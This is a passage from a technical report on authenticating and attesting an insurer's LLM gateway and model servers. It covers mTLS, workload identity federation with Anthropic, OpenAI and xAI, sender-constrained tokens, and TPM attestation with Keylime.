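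A gateway can run into the same problem without any outside partner. It acts as a server to the claims service and a client to the records model, and an administrator may have installed one public certificate for both roles. The gateway now needs a separate client certificate from a private CA. Let's Encrypt says that a private CA is better for many uses of client authentication, and it is better here too. A public CA will issue a certificate to anyone who controls a domain, so a gateway that trusted one for client authentication would have only its list of allowed names to block unauthorized clients.

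The maximum lifetime of public certificates is also falling. According to Encryption Consulting, it fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. Even 47 days is more than a thousand times SPIRE's one-hour lifetime, so these certificates still need revocation.

### Load balancers and forwarded identity

mTLS authenticates the two ends of a connection, and the gateway is not always one of them. Large installations run several copies of the gateway behind a load balancer, which distributes the incoming requests. If the balancer needs to read a request to decide where to send it, it has to end the TLS connection itself (TLS termination). It checks the claims service's certificate, then opens a second connection to one of the gateways. That gateway never sees the claims service's certificate. The balancer usually passes the name on in an HTTP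 header, a line of text at the top of the request.

An intruder on the internal network could bypass the balancer, connect directly to the gateway and add a forged header with the claims service's SPIFFE ID. To prevent this, the gateway must accept the header only over a connection on which the balancer has authenticated itself, for example with its own client certificate. A low-privilege user with a valid certificate could also send a forged header through the balancer. If the balancer adds the true header below the forged one, the gateway may read the wrong one. Authenticating the balancer does not prevent this, so the balancer must also delete any incoming copy of the header before it writes its own.

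The balancer can also send the identity in a signed JWT. The gateway then checks the signature and can detect an invented name, whichever route the request took. SPIFFE has a JWT form of its identity document for this purpose, but youngju.dev (2026) recommends it only where mTLS cannot run end to end, because anyone who steals a JWT can reuse it until it expires. Alternatively, the balancer can forward the encrypted bytes without decrypting them. The claims service and the gateway then authenticate each other directly, but the balancer can no longer route requests by their content.

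Every machine that ends a TLS connection, including the gateway, holds the prompts as plaintext. A service mesh places proxies next to an organisation's programs to handle their encryption, and Ma and Honda describe how these proxies end and restart mTLS along the way. A medical record sent to the records model may therefore be readable in several programs besides the gateway.

### LinkedIn's experience

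*Hard-Earned Lessons in Access Control at Scale* (Mahto and Singh, 2025) describes how LinkedIn put its internal applications behind a reverse proxy, a server that receives requests on their behalf, much as an LLM gateway does for models. The mTLS connection ends at the proxy, which checks the device certificate's issuer, expiry date and revocation status. The proxy identifies the employee separately through single sign-on, the company-wide login. It then applies central access rules, such as one against simultaneous logins from distant places, and passes the result to the application in a header containing a JWT signed by the proxy.

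Much of the trouble came from the systems around mTLS. Each application had previously managed its own logins, which added so many cookies and headers to requests that some servers rejected them as too large (HTTP error 431). The central proxy removes the need for these logins, but applications could behave unpredictably while both systems ran side by side. Support for client certificates varied between programming languages and even between versions of Python. Apple's Keychain, which stores certificates on Macs, interfered with some mTLS connections, and older internal tools could not present a certificate at all. LinkedIn wrote client libraries and extended its command-line tools to deal with these problems.

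The proxy also became a single point of failure. An outage, a configuration mistake or a fault in the login system could cut off applications across the company, including the tools engineers would need to fix the problem. Mahto and Singh recommend a separate emergency access route, cached tokens and fallback logins. An LLM gateway needs similar plans, but if its fallback accepts an API key alone, an attacker with a stolen key could bypass mTLS, and may be able to trigger the fallback by causing an outage.

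They give no counts of outages and no measurements of delay, so their account shows what can go wrong but not how often. It also concerns employees' devices. The insurer controls the claims service's software and would meet fewer oddities there, but they would return if developers called the gateway from their laptops.

### What mTLS costs

Client authentication adds little time to a TLS handshake. Ma and Honda timed 10,000 connections for each type of certificate between two servers on a fast local network. With ECDSA, a common modern signature method, the average handshake took 422 microseconds when only the server authenticated and 463 when both sides did. With the older RSA-2048, the average rose from 842 to 1,095 microseconds, largely because an RSA signature takes about 200 microseconds to compute and an ECDSA signature about 15.

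Distance matters far more. In *PQC Migration*, Rahul, Hanawal and colleagues (2026) opened a new mTLS connection for every request and added artificial network delay. Their times cover the handshake, one small web request and its response. The last column divides each time by 100 to approximate the added time per request when 100 requests share a connection.

| Added network delay | One new connection | Share per request over 100 requests |
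|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5 ms | 0.17 ms |
| 1 ms | 25 ms | 0.25 ms |
| 10 ms | 98 ms | 0.98 ms |
| 25 ms | 217 ms | 2.2 ms |

Each extra millisecond of network delay added about 8 milliseconds to the response time, because messages cross the network several times before the answer arrives. Rahul and colleagues did not test ordinary TLS for comparison, and most of this time would remain without client certificates. The claims service can reduce this delay by keeping a few connections to the gateway open and sending many prompts over each.

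Session resumption can also save time when a client reconnects, but less reliably. *Network Impact of Post-Quantum Certificate Chain sizes on Time to First Byte* (2026) reports that, over 16 months of real traffic, clients resumed an earlier session in 94% of TLS 1.3 connections to content delivery networks but only 46% of those to other servers. Ma and Honda expect resumption to fail often inside clouds, where the program that stored the earlier session may no longer exist.

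Once a connection is open, mTLS mainly adds processing load. Bremler Barr, Lavi and colleagues (2024), in *Technical Report*, sent a steady stream of requests over long-lived connections and measured the latency of the slowest 1%. Adding mTLS raised that latency by no more than 3%, but processor and memory use rose by up to 100%. The test server waited 200 milliseconds before each answer, which makes the percentage increase in latency smaller, but the absolute increase was still at most about 7 milliseconds.

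Service meshes did much worse in the same tests. With mTLS on, latency rose by 8% with Istio Ambient, 33% with Linkerd, 99% with Cilium and 166% with the standard version of Istio. For Istio, Bremler Barr and colleagues attribute much of the increase to other work that its proxies do by default, such as parsing every HTTP request. An insurer that wants only mTLS between three programs can avoid most of the added latency by configuring mTLS in the programs themselves.

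### Adaptive mTLS

Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adaptive-Controlled Mutual TLS for Large Language Model Systems* that fixed mTLS settings suit LLM systems badly because traffic comes in bursts and servers constantly appear and disappear. They propose a controller that monitors connection errors, handshake times, unusual requests, the age of each program's attestation and whether the service is meeting its speed targets. In response, the controller adjusts how often clients renew certificates, which key types they use, whether they may resume sessions and when they must prove again that they hold their keys. They aim to preserve the guarantees of mTLS while limiting delays under heavy load.

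The abstract reports no measurements and supports the proposal only with an argument from design. The measured delays above weaken the proposal's premise. If client authentication adds a fraction of a millisecond to a handshake, and an open connection spreads that over many prompts, a controller can save little time on a model that takes seconds to answer. Adaptation also creates a new target. If the controller permits more resumption when the system is busy, an attacker can loosen the settings by making the system busy. A controller that could only tighten the settings, for example by demanding a new handshake from a caller whose requests have changed character, would be safer but would give up most of the promised savings.

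### A valid key in the wrong hands

mTLS identifies the holder of a private key and leaves authorisation to other controls. *Federating Trust Perimeters* puts the boundary plainly: "SPIFFE strictly solves authentication." A low-privilege user with a genuine certificate could have exploited the permission flaws in LiteLLM just as well over mTLS.

A certificate also does not reveal that an intruder has altered the program holding the key. Ma and Honda assume in their threat model that an attacker may take over any individual service and misuse its credentials. Some designs tie the key to particular software by issuing a certificate only after hardware attestation, but ordinary mTLS does not.

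Mutual TLS also does not stop a prompt injection in a claimant's document, because an uncompromised claims service sends the document over a properly authenticated connection. Someone who can only watch the network sees ciphertext, but can still estimate the length of each prompt and answer unless the two sides add padding.

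## Replacing API keys for cloud-hosted models

The insurer can require client certificates on connections from the claims service and to the records model because it runs both ends of each. To reach the provider, it needs a credential that the provider accepts, which has usually been an API key. Anthropic and OpenAI now also accept short-lived tokens, OpenAI and xAI can require a client certificate, and the large cloud platforms sell access to models that customers authenticate to through the platform's own identity system.

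### The static key

A provider key is a bearer secret that normally works until someone deletes it. The gateway has to store the key where its own software can read it, so an intruder on the gateway can read it too. OpenAI lets customers restrict access to listed network addresses, which would block someone using a stolen key from elsewhere but not an intruder using it from the gateway.

OpenAI's *Production best practices* recommends giving each application a key that belongs to a service account (an identity for a program), so that the application does not depend on one developer's key. It also strongly recommends setting expiry dates and replacing keys regularly. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), customers have been able to set expiry dates on project keys since 10 September 2026, and administrators can enforce a maximum lifetime. Since 15 September, administrators can also forbid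 new keys altogether. Both administrator controls apply only to new keys, so the insurer still has to find and delete its old ones.

Even with an expiry date, a 90-day key can give a thief up to 90 days of access.

### An exchange instead of a stored secret

With workload identity federation, the gateway stores no provider key. The insurer's infrastructure already issues evidence of the gateway's identity, as SPIRE does inside the insurer's network, and the provider agrees to accept it. This evidence is usually a JWT in the format of OpenID Connect (OIDC), a widely used login standard. The standard's term for a JWT's fields is "claims", but "fields" avoids confusion with insurance claims here.

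1. An administrator tells the provider in advance which issuer to trust and which field values to accept.
2. The platform on which the gateway runs gives it a signed JWT. The main fields name the issuer (`iss`), the program (`sub`, for subject), the intended recipient (`aud`, for audience) and the expiry time (`exp`).
3. The gateway sends this identity token to the provider's token endpoint.
4. The provider checks the signature with the issuer's public key, checks the expiry time and compares the other fields with the administrator's rule.
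5. If everything matches, the provider returns a short-lived access token. The gateway sends this token with its prompts in place of an API key and repeats the exchange before the token expires.

The provider now relies on the insurer's issuer. Anyone who can sign tokens with the issuer's private key can obtain access as the gateway, so an insurer that federates through SPIRE has another reason to protect the SPIRE server.

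### Anthropic's issuer, rule and service account

Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes three records that an administrator creates in its console. The issuer record identifies the system that signs the identity tokens and the source of its public keys. The service account is the identity under which the gateway will act at Anthropic, and it has no password. The federation rule connects the two. The insurer's rule could look like this:

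| Part of the rule | Setting |
|---|---|
| Issuer | The insurer's SPIRE server |
| Subject | `spiffe://insurer.example/ns/ai/sa/llm-gateway` |
| Audience | `https://api.anthropic.com` |
| Service account | `letter-drafting` |
| Scope | `workspace:inference` |
| Token lifetime | 3,600 seconds |

The gateway names the rule in its request, and Anthropic evaluates only that rule. Whichever check the identity token fails, the gateway receives the same message, "Authentication failed", so an outsider cannot work out the rule from the error messages. The administrator can see the reason for the failure in the console.

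Much of the security depends on how narrow the rule is. GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs for software projects, uses one issuer address for many customers, so a rule for that issuer has to specify the customer's own repository. Anthropic's *Token reference* warns of the same problem with tokens from the company's Claude Tag product, where the issuer and signature prove only that Anthropic issued the token. Someone can also delete a Google service account and create another with the same email address, so the rule in Anthropic's *Use WIF with Google Cloud* matches the account's unique number as well as its address.

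The audience condition is optional in an Anthropic rule, but the insurer should set it. Without it, Anthropic would accept an identity token that the same issuer had given the gateway for use with another service. That service could forward the token to Anthropic and get access as the gateway.

The default scope, `workspace:developer`, gives the same access as an API key for that workspace, including stored files and agents. Anthropic's *WIF reference* recommends the narrower `workspace:inference` for programs that only call models. Anthropic doesn't offer narrower scopes for individual resources, so the gateway still has to enforce its own list of permitted models.

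If Anthropic cannot reach the SPIRE server over the internet, the administrator can upload SPIRE's public keys. The administrator then has to upload the new public key each time SPIRE changes its signing key, or Anthropic will reject every identity token signed with the new signing key.

### How long Anthropic's token lasts

The access token lasts for the rule's lifetime or twice the remaining life of the identity token, whichever is shorter, but never less than 60 seconds.

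| Rule's lifetime | Left on the identity token | Access token lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 3,600 s | 3,000 s | 3,600 s |
| 3,600 s | 600 s | 1,200 s |
| 600 s | 600 s | 600 s |
| 3,600 s | 20 s | 60 s |

In the second row, the access token outlives the identity token by ten minutes. A rule may allow up to 24 hours, but by default Anthropic rejects identity tokens issued with a lifetime of more than one hour. This limits access tokens to about two hours unless the administrator raises the one-hour limit. The console's setup wizard suggests 600 seconds.

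Short token lifetimes make the gateway depend on the issuer and Anthropic's token endpoint. Anthropic's client library first tries to renew a token 120 seconds before it expires and stops using the old one 30 seconds before. So if the SPIRE server fails just before a renewal, the gateway has about 90 seconds before its requests to Anthropic start to fail. A longer token lifetime gives it more time when the outage begins soon after a renewal, but the worst case is still about 90 seconds.

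Anthropic also treats an identity token as single-use if it has a unique identifier, the `jti` field. This prevents a thief from exchanging a token that the gateway has already exchanged. Tokens without a `jti` field lack this protection. The check can also lock out a legitimate gateway that restarts and presents the same token again. An administrator can switch the check off, but only for the whole issuer, which removes the protection from every rule that uses that issuer.

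### The leftover key

A team can finish setting up federation and still be using its old API key, because Anthropic's client library gives a key in the environment variable `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` precedence over the federation settings. Requests keep succeeding, so nothing alerts the team. A key left in that variable as an emergency backup would therefore be the only credential in use.

To migrate, the team sets up federation alongside the key, removes the variable everywhere and runs Anthropic's `ant auth status` command to see which credential the program uses. The team then deletes the key in the console. This protects the insurer because a stolen copy works until the key is deleted, even if the gateway no longer uses it.

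Defakto's *Tutorial*, documentation from an identity vendor, describes the same precedence in OpenAI's library, which uses a key in `OPENAI_API_KEY` ahead of federation. OpenAI states that Codex does the opposite and uses federation ahead of API keys and stored logins if either federation variable is present. A company that uses both has to check each one separately. A gateway that builds its own requests needs its own check, because neither order applies to it.

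### OpenAI's tokens and certificates

OpenAI released federation on 26 May 2026. Its equivalent of Anthropic's rule is a service account mapping, a list of fields and required values. OpenAI issues a token only if exactly one enabled mapping matches. If that mapping sets no permissions, the token gets all of the service account's API access.

The insurer's SPIRE server can take part only with the JWT form of its identity document. OpenAI's *Configuring workload identity federation for SPIFFE* also requires the token to include the issuer and issue time, which the SPIFFE standard leaves optional. OpenAI's access token lasts at most an hour and, according to OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange*, expires no later than the identity token. If the identity token has 600 seconds left, OpenAI's access token lasts at most 600 seconds, compared with 1,200 under the Anthropic rule above.

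OpenAI can also require mutual TLS. According to OpenAI's *Mutual TLS*, the administrator first uploads the insurer's CA certificate, which has no effect until it is activated for a project or the whole organisation. Every request there must then include an accepted client certificate as well as the usual bearer credential, which may be an API key, so a copied key no longer works on its own.

OpenAI's *Configure workload identity federation with X.509 certificates* describes how the gateway can also use its certificate in place of the API key. The gateway connects to a special token endpoint over mTLS and specifies a service account. OpenAI takes the gateway's identity from the certificate, so the request contains no identity token. OpenAI checks that the certificate leads back to the insurer's CA, derives a subject from a field such as the common name, and looks for a mapping that matches.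 It then returns a bearer token that expires after an hour or when the certificate does, whichever comes first. The gateway sends its prompts to OpenAI's mTLS address with the token and a certificate.

OpenAI accepts any certificate on the second connection that satisfies the same mTLS policy, even if a different certificate was used to obtain the token. The office-printer program also has a certificate from the insurer's CA, so an intruder who controlled that program and copied the gateway's token from a log could send prompts as the gateway. The insurer can prevent this by using a separate CA for the gateway or adding a filter that accepts only the gateway's name.

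OpenAI does not check certificate revocation lists or OCSP, so if someone steals the gateway's private key, revoking the certificate at the insurer's CA has no effect at OpenAI. The insurer can disable the mapping, which stops new tokens for the gateway, or deactivate the CA certificate, which cuts off every client that relies on it. A filter can exclude the stolen certificate by name, but filters cannot match on serial number, so the replacement certificate would need a different name. Short-lived certificates avoid most of this work.

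Customers also can't combine mTLS with Private Link, which connects them to OpenAI over a private Azure network path. Private Link keeps traffic off the public internet, but mTLS is the stronger control under zero trust because only its certificate identifies the caller.

OpenAI's changelog lists mTLS and X.509 federation as generally available since 29 August 2026. According to an OpenAI help page, however, mTLS is still in beta and customers must request support for intermediate certificates, which the developer guide describes as available by default. The help page is probably out of date, since the changelog and developer guide are consistent with each other. Federation for Codex is still in beta, and Codex does not support the X.509 exchange.

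### xAI's certificates

xAI's *mTLS Authentication*, as it stood in April 2026, describes a simpler arrangement. A customer asks xAI's support staff to enable mTLS and sends them its CA certificate and the common name in its client certificates. xAI then checks the certificate and the API key on every request. The setting applies to the whole team rather than to individual keys, and mTLS is available only at xAI's global address unless the customer makes other arrangements.

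The gateway therefore still stores a long-lived API key, but a thief who copies only that key cannot use it. An intruder on the gateway could copy both the API key and the certificate's private key, then send requests from elsewhere.

| Arrangement | Default or maximum life of the bearer credential | What else a thief needs |
|---|---|---|
| Static API key | Unlimited unless the customer sets an expiry date | Nothing |
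| Anthropic, federation | One hour by default | Nothing |
| OpenAI, JWT exchange | One hour at most | Nothing, unless mTLS is active |
| OpenAI, X.509 exchange | One hour at most | Any accepted certificate and its private key |
| xAI, API key with mTLS | Until someone replaces the key | An accepted certificate and its private key |

### Buying models through a cloud platform

An organisation can also reach some models through Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. The gateway then uses the cloud's identity and access management (IAM) system, which also controls access to storage and databases, and needs no key from the model's developer. For example, Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for hosted models, has offered OpenAI's models since June 2026.

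On AWS, a program typically assumes a role, receives temporary credentials and uses them to sign each request. The secret signing key never travels over the network, so someone who intercepts a request cannot use it to send a different prompt. On Azure and Google Cloud, the program usually gets a short-lived bearer token from the platform, much as it would under federation. For example, Anthropic's command-line tool uses Google's standard credentials when it calls Claude on Google Cloud.

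A gateway outside the cloud can use federation to authenticate to it. Google Cloud's *Workload identity federation with X.509 certificates* describes how a program with a certificate from its organisation's own CA can exchange it over mTLS for short-lived Google credentials. Federation also lets a gateway on AWS use its AWS identity to call OpenAI directly. OpenAI's *Configuring workload identity federation for AWS* has the administrator register an issuer address that belongs to one AWS account, which avoids the problem of sharing an issuer with other accounts.

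IAM can also restrict access more finely than Anthropic's scopes can. An AWS policy can allow a role to call only one named model, so AWS would reject a request for any other model even if a bug in the gateway let it through.

The main risk is that programs running on a cloud machine can easily use its identity. Programs often get their tokens from a metadata server, which is reached at a local address and requires no password, and an intruder's program may be able to do the same. Giving the gateway its own machine or container, with an identity that can only call the permitted models, limits what such a program can reach.

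Bedrock and Azure both still offer API keys for their models, so an administrator who wants only IAM access has to disable or forbid the keys.

### Tokens that work only with a key

The access tokens from Anthropic and OpenAI are bearer tokens. These token exchanges belong to the OAuth family of standards. Two OAuth specifications describe sender-constrained tokens, which work only with a particular private key.

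RFC 8705, published in 2020, ties a token to a client certificate. The provider puts a hash of the certificate in the token's `cnf` (confirmation) field when issuing it. When a caller sends the token with a prompt, the provider hashes the certificate on that connection and compares the two. The TLS handshake has already proved that the caller holds the certificate's private key. In the office printer example, the printer program's certificate would produce a different hash, and OpenAI would refuse the request.

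RFC 9449, published in 2023, defines Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which works without client certificates. The gateway creates a key pair, and the provider puts a hash of the public key in the token. With each request, the gateway sends a signed proof containing the request's method and URL, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. The provider checks the signature and confirms that the public key matches the hash in the token. Because the proof travels in an HTTP header, it can pass through a load balancer that terminates TLS.

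Either method would have limited the damage from the LiteLLM flaws that let a user redirect the gateway's outgoing requests and collect the provider keys. With ordinary federation, the attacker's server would receive an access token that works at the provider until it expires, and the attacker could repeat the attack to get a new one. Under RFC 8705, the attacker would lack the private key needed to use the token. Under RFC 9449, the provider would reject the captured proof because it would contain the address of the attacker's server.

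Sender-constrained tokens have their own drawbacks. A token bound to a certificate under RFC 8705 stops working when the gateway changes that certificate, so with SPIRE's defaults the gateway would need a new token every half hour. DPoP adds a signature to each request, which takes negligible time compared with generating the model's answer. The signature does not cover the prompt, so a proxy that decrypts the request could still change the prompt.

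Neither method stops an intruder who controls the gateway and can use its private key there. If the gateway keeps the key in hardware that doesn't allow export, the intruder can use the key only while they have access to the machine.

Anthropic's exchange always returns a token of type "Bearer". OpenAI states that its X.509 tokens use neither DPoP nor a `cnf` field. OpenAI already has the client's certificate at both steps of its X.509 exchange, so it could add the RFC 8705 check without asking customers for new credentials.

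### One service account, many users

If all the insurer's prompts reach a provider under one service account, the provider cannot tell the claims handlers apart. Anthropic records every exchange and request against the service account (*Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation*, 2026), and OpenAI's federated API tokens also act as a service account rather than a person. If one handler uses the provider's model to write fraudulent letters, the provider's log contains only the gateway's identity. The departments also share one usage limit, so a faulty script in one department can use up the allowance for everyone unless the gateway sets separate limits.

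The insurer could create a service account for each application or department. The provider's logs and bills would then separate, for example, the claims service from the marketing department. But if the gateway can obtain tokens for all of these accounts, an intruder on the gateway can too, so the separation helps with accounting more than with security. It would also be hard to extend to individuals, because an administrator would have to maintain a mapping for every employee, and OpenAI allows at most 2,500 mappings per organisation (50 identity providers with 50 mappings each).

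As a partial remedy, OpenAI lets a client attach a `safety_identifier` to a request to identify the end user, and since June 2026 a dashboard has shown blocked requests by identifier. The insurer could compute the identifier from the handler's staff number and a secret key. OpenAI could then single out one handler's requests without learning who the handler is. A plain hash of the staff number would not hide the handler's identity, since anyone could hash every possible staff number and compare the results. The gateway should set the identifier, because OpenAI cannot check it and a caller who chose it could impersonate a colleague.

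To trace a provider's record back to a person, the insurer needs logs that connect every step. If OpenAI reports a problem with a request, the gateway's log must link OpenAI's request number to the gateway's own, along with the time, the name in the caller's certificate, the virtual key, the service account and the model that answered. The certificate identifies only the claims service, so that service must log the claims handler and the case under the same gateway request number. None of these logs should contain the access token, because anyone who read it before it expired could use it.

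LiteLLM writes its logs after it returns the answer, so a crash before the log is written could leave a request in the provider's records but not in the insurer's. The gateway can prevent this by creating a log entry before it forwards the prompt and completing the entry afterwards. The insurer can then compare its log with the provider's records. A request under the gateway's service account that appears in Anthropic's records but not in the gateway's log would be a strong sign that someone else is using the gateway's credentials.

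## TPM attestation of devices and servers

The private key behind a certificate is often an ordinary file that an intruder can copy, and the certificate does not reveal changes to the machine. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) addresses both problems. This small security processor is either a separate chip or a protected part of the main processor's firmware. It can create a key pair and sign with the private key, but it has no command for exporting a private key that it created as non-exportable. It also records the software the machine loaded at startup and can sign that record for another computer to check.

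### How a TPM records a boot

Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-TLS*, describe the TPM's 24 Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs), numbered 0 to 23. The registers that record startup return to a fixed value at each reboot. Until then, software can change them only through an operation called extend. Gedela and Yaswanth (2026), in *TPM-Attest*, give the rule for registers that use the hash function SHA-256:

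`new PCR = SHA-256(old PCR || measurement digest)`

The measurement digest is a hash of a piece of software, and `||` joins two values end to end. Each program in the startup sequence measures the next before handing over control. The firmware measures the bootloader, which then measures the operating system's kernel.

A toy rule with three-digit numbers shows the effect. The rule multiplies the old value by 31, adds the measurement and keeps the last three digits. The genuine bootloader has the measurement 412, an altered one has 413, and the kernel has 257 in both cases.

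| Step | Genuine bootloader | Altered bootloader |
|---|---|---|
| Reboot | 000 | 000 |
| Firmware extends the bootloader's measurement | 0 × 31 + 412 → 412 | 0 × 31 + 413 → 413 |
| Bootloader extends the kernel's measurement | 412 × 31 + 257 = 13,029 → 029 | 413 × 31 + 257 = 13,060 → 060 |

The kernel is identical, but the final values differ. The altered bootloader cannot erase its own measurement, because the firmware recorded it before the bootloader ran. Under the toy rule, it could still hide the change by extending the register with 169, since 60 × 31 + 169 = 2,029 and the register would again show 029. With SHA-256, nobody can feasibly find such a number.

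The registers record different parts of the boot process. PCR 7 covers the settings for Secure Boot, a separate feature that makes the firmware refuse any bootloader without an accepted signature. According to openSUSE's *Remote Attestation with Keylime*, the GRUB bootloader can record command lines and the files it reads, including the kernel, in PCRs 8 and 9. An old kernel with a known flaw may still have a valid signature and pass Secure Boot, but a verifier can identify it by its measurement.

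A register holds only one hash, so the machine also keeps an event log that lists every measurement in order. The log is an ordinary file that an intruder can edit. To check it, another computer starts from the reset value, applies the extend rule to each entry and compares the result with the register.

This check depends on the operating system measuring what its documentation says it measures. *TPMSpy* (2026) traced TPM use from 2020 to 2025 in versions of Linux built on systemd, a widely used startup program. It found that on machines with an encrypted root volume (the main disk partition), an inconsistency in the event log makes remote attestation ineffective. A server that handles medical records would probably have an encrypted disk, so the insurer should test attestation on that configuration before relying on it.

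### From a quote to a decision

The IETF's RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives standard names to the parties in remote attestation. The attester supplies evidence, the verifier evaluates it, and the relying party acts on the result. Here the attester is the server that runs the records model, the verifier is a program on a separate machine, and the relying party is the gateway.

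1. The verifier sends the model server a nonce (a random number used once) and a list of registers.
2. The model server's TPM signs a statement that contains the nonce and a hash of those registers' values. This signed statement is a quote.
3. The model server returns the quote with its event log.
4. The verifier checks the signature and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, so the quote cannot be an old recording.
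5. The verifier recalculates the registers from the log and checks them against the quote.
6. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values, the hashes of software that the insurer has approved.
7. The verifier issues a result, and the gateway applies its own rule to decide whether to send prompts to the server.

The result can reach the gateway in two ways. In the passport model, as Birkholz and colleagues call it, the model server collects a signed result from the verifier and presents it to the gateway, as it would a certificate. In the background-check model, the model server gives its evidence to the gateway, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for an answer. The gateway can still accept a passport when the verifier is down, but the server may no longer be in the healthy state that the passport describes.

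The verifier needs to run on a separate machine from the one it checks. In *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action*, Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) tested a roadside computer that decides whether an emergency vehicle gets a green light. Its verifier ran on the same host, and they point out that an intruder who took over the host could suppress an unfavorable verdict.

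### Tying the signing key to a genuine TPM

Anyone can generate a key and sign a false quote with it, so the verifier must confirm that the key belongs to a real TPM. Each TPM has an endorsement key (EK), for which the manufacturer can issue a certificate. The EK is normally used only for decryption, so a second key, the attestation key (AK), signs the quotes. The TPM will not use the AK to sign a quote fabricated by other software.

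To link the TPM's endorsement key (EK) and attestation key (AK), the model server sends the insurer's enrolment server the EK certificate and the public half of the AK. The enrolment server checks that an approved manufacturer issued the certificate, then encrypts a random secret to the EK and attaches the AK's name, a hash of the AK's public half. The TPM releases the secret only if it holds an AK with that name. When the model server proves that it has the secret, the enrolment server records that the two keys are in the same TPM.

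A rented virtual machine usually has a virtual TPM, which is software that the cloud provider runs and whose keys the provider certifies. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) treats everything in a virtual TPM as visible to the host's operating system and hypervisor. A quote from a virtual TPM can reveal an intruder inside the virtual machine, but it is weak evidence that the host administrator has not tampered with the machine.

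### Recording files after startup

Boot measurements stop at the kernel, and Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) continues from there. When a program starts or loads a library, IMA hashes the file, adds an entry to its own log and extends PCR 10. An administrator's policy determines which other files IMA measures.

When a gateway is written in Python, as LiteLLM is, Linux runs the Python interpreter, which reads the gateway's code as ordinary files. A policy that covers only executed programs and libraries would record the interpreter but miss a malicious callback, the kind of plug-in that Obsidian Security showed an intruder could leave behind. To catch the callback, the insurer would have to add a rule for every Python file the gateway reads.

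Even a good IMA policy leaves gaps. In 2025, a researcher testing IMA reported on the linux-integrity mailing list that its log may not show every time a program ran. Sasaki and colleagues cite an experiment in which Ruffin and colleagues found five ways to evade detection by IMA.

Keylime is open-source software that runs the whole procedure for many machines. An agent on each machine collects quotes and IMA logs, a registrar links AKs to EKs, and a verifier checks the evidence repeatedly and sends an alert when a machine fails. Administrators manage it with a command-line tool. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory developed Keylime, and a 2021 MIT article covers its deployment in IBM's cloud. The registrar needs as much protection as the verifier. Red Hat notes that Keylime trusts the registrar implicitly, so an intruder who compromised it could register their own key as a genuine AK.

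### Admitting a staff laptop

Suppose a developer at the insurer wants to use a coding agent through the gateway. Before handing over the laptop, the IT department creates a key pair in the laptop's TPM and issues a certificate for the public key from the company's CA. Malware on the laptop could use the private key but could not copy it to another machine.

Manufacturers can also install such an identity at the factory. SPIRL's *TPM Device Identity* calls this an initial device identifier and the owner's version a local one. The insurer needs the local one because a factory certificate identifies the laptop but does not show that it belongs to the insurer. Birkholz and colleagues use the same example of a company that does not want "every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer" on its network.

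When the developer logs in, the laptop sends a quote to the verifier. The standard Keylime agent waits for the verifier to connect to it, which is difficult if the laptop is behind a home router. The manual for Keylime 7.14.2 also covers a push-model agent, which initiates the connection to the verifier. The gateway admits the laptop only if it presents its certificate, the verifier has approved it and the developer has logged in. The login is needed because the TPM identifies the machine, not the person using it.

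The insurer should probably check less on laptops than on servers. Laptop models differ, staff install their own programs, and a full list of approved files would soon be out of date. Checking PCR 7 and the kernel would at least catch a laptop with Secure Boot disabled or an unapproved kernel. An IMA log would also give the employer a list of the programs the developer had run since startup, and Birkholz and colleagues warn that attestation evidence may contain personal information. IMA exists only on Linux. Macs have no TPM, so they need Apple's own attestation service.

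### Admitting a model server

A model server does one job with software the insurer chooses, so the insurer can keep a complete list of approved files for it. When a new server joins the pool for the records model, the verifier checks its firmware, kernel, drivers and model-serving program. *Trusting the Cloud-Native Edge* (2024) applies the same idea to Kubernetes, using Keylime to compare each machine that runs containers against known good values.

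The insurer can admit only servers that are able to decrypt a secret. According to Red Hat's *Configuring Keylime for runtime monitoring*, Keylime can send a machine an encrypted file that the machine can decrypt only if it satisfies the TPM policy and its files match the approved list. That file could contain the key that decrypts the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so a server that failed the check could not run the model.

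SPIRE, which issues the insurer's workload certificates, can also use the TPM. With SPIRE's TPM plug-in, each machine must already have a device identity key (DevID) in its TPM, with a certificate from a CA that the SPIRE server trusts. InfraCloud's *Device & Workload Authentication using TPM, SPIRE & Envoy* describes two challenges for the SPIRE agent. In the first, the agent proves that the machine has the private key for its DevID certificate. In the second, it uses the EK and AK to prove that this key is inside a genuine TPM. The SPIRE server accepts the agent only after it passes both, and the agent can then obtain certificates for the programs on that machine.

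These checks identify the machine requesting a certificate but not the software it booted. The version of the plug-in documented on pkg.go.dev has settings for DevID and EK CA certificates but none for expected PCR values. An alternative on GitHub, *spire tpm plugin*, takes a directory of CA certificates or a directory of hashes that identify individual TPMs. With either plug-in, a registered server with an altered kernel could still get a certificate.

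To close this gap, the insurer can configure the TPM to allow use of the DevID key only while certain registers hold approved values. A server that boots an altered kernel then cannot answer SPIRE's challenge. Alternatively, a small program can remove a server from SPIRE whenever Keylime reports a failure. Certificates already issued would remain valid for up to an hour under SPIRE's defaults, so the gateway should also drop the server from its pool at once. If that leaves no healthy server, the gateway must refuse medical records rather than send them to the provider's model.

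### How long attestation takes

Gedela and Yaswanth timed 50 attestations on a desktop computer, as part of a system that checks players' machines before an online game. *Proof of Cloud* reports 500 runs of each operation on cloud machines. Nikou and colleagues made 50 measurements on their roadside system.

| Operation | Average time |
|---|---|
| Quote, firmware TPM on a desktop (Gedela and Yaswanth) | 2.1 s |
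| Quote, hardware TPM on a server (*Proof of Cloud*) | 0.55 s |
| Quote, virtual TPM (*Proof of Cloud*) | 0.3 s |
| Check of the event log against the registers (*Proof of Cloud*) | 0.2 s |
| First full attestation with about 8,000 IMA entries (Gedela and Yaswanth) | 15 s |
| Repeat attestation with earlier entries cached (Gedela and Yaswanth) | 3 s |
| Request for the verifier's latest verdict (Nikou and colleagues) | 0.033 s |

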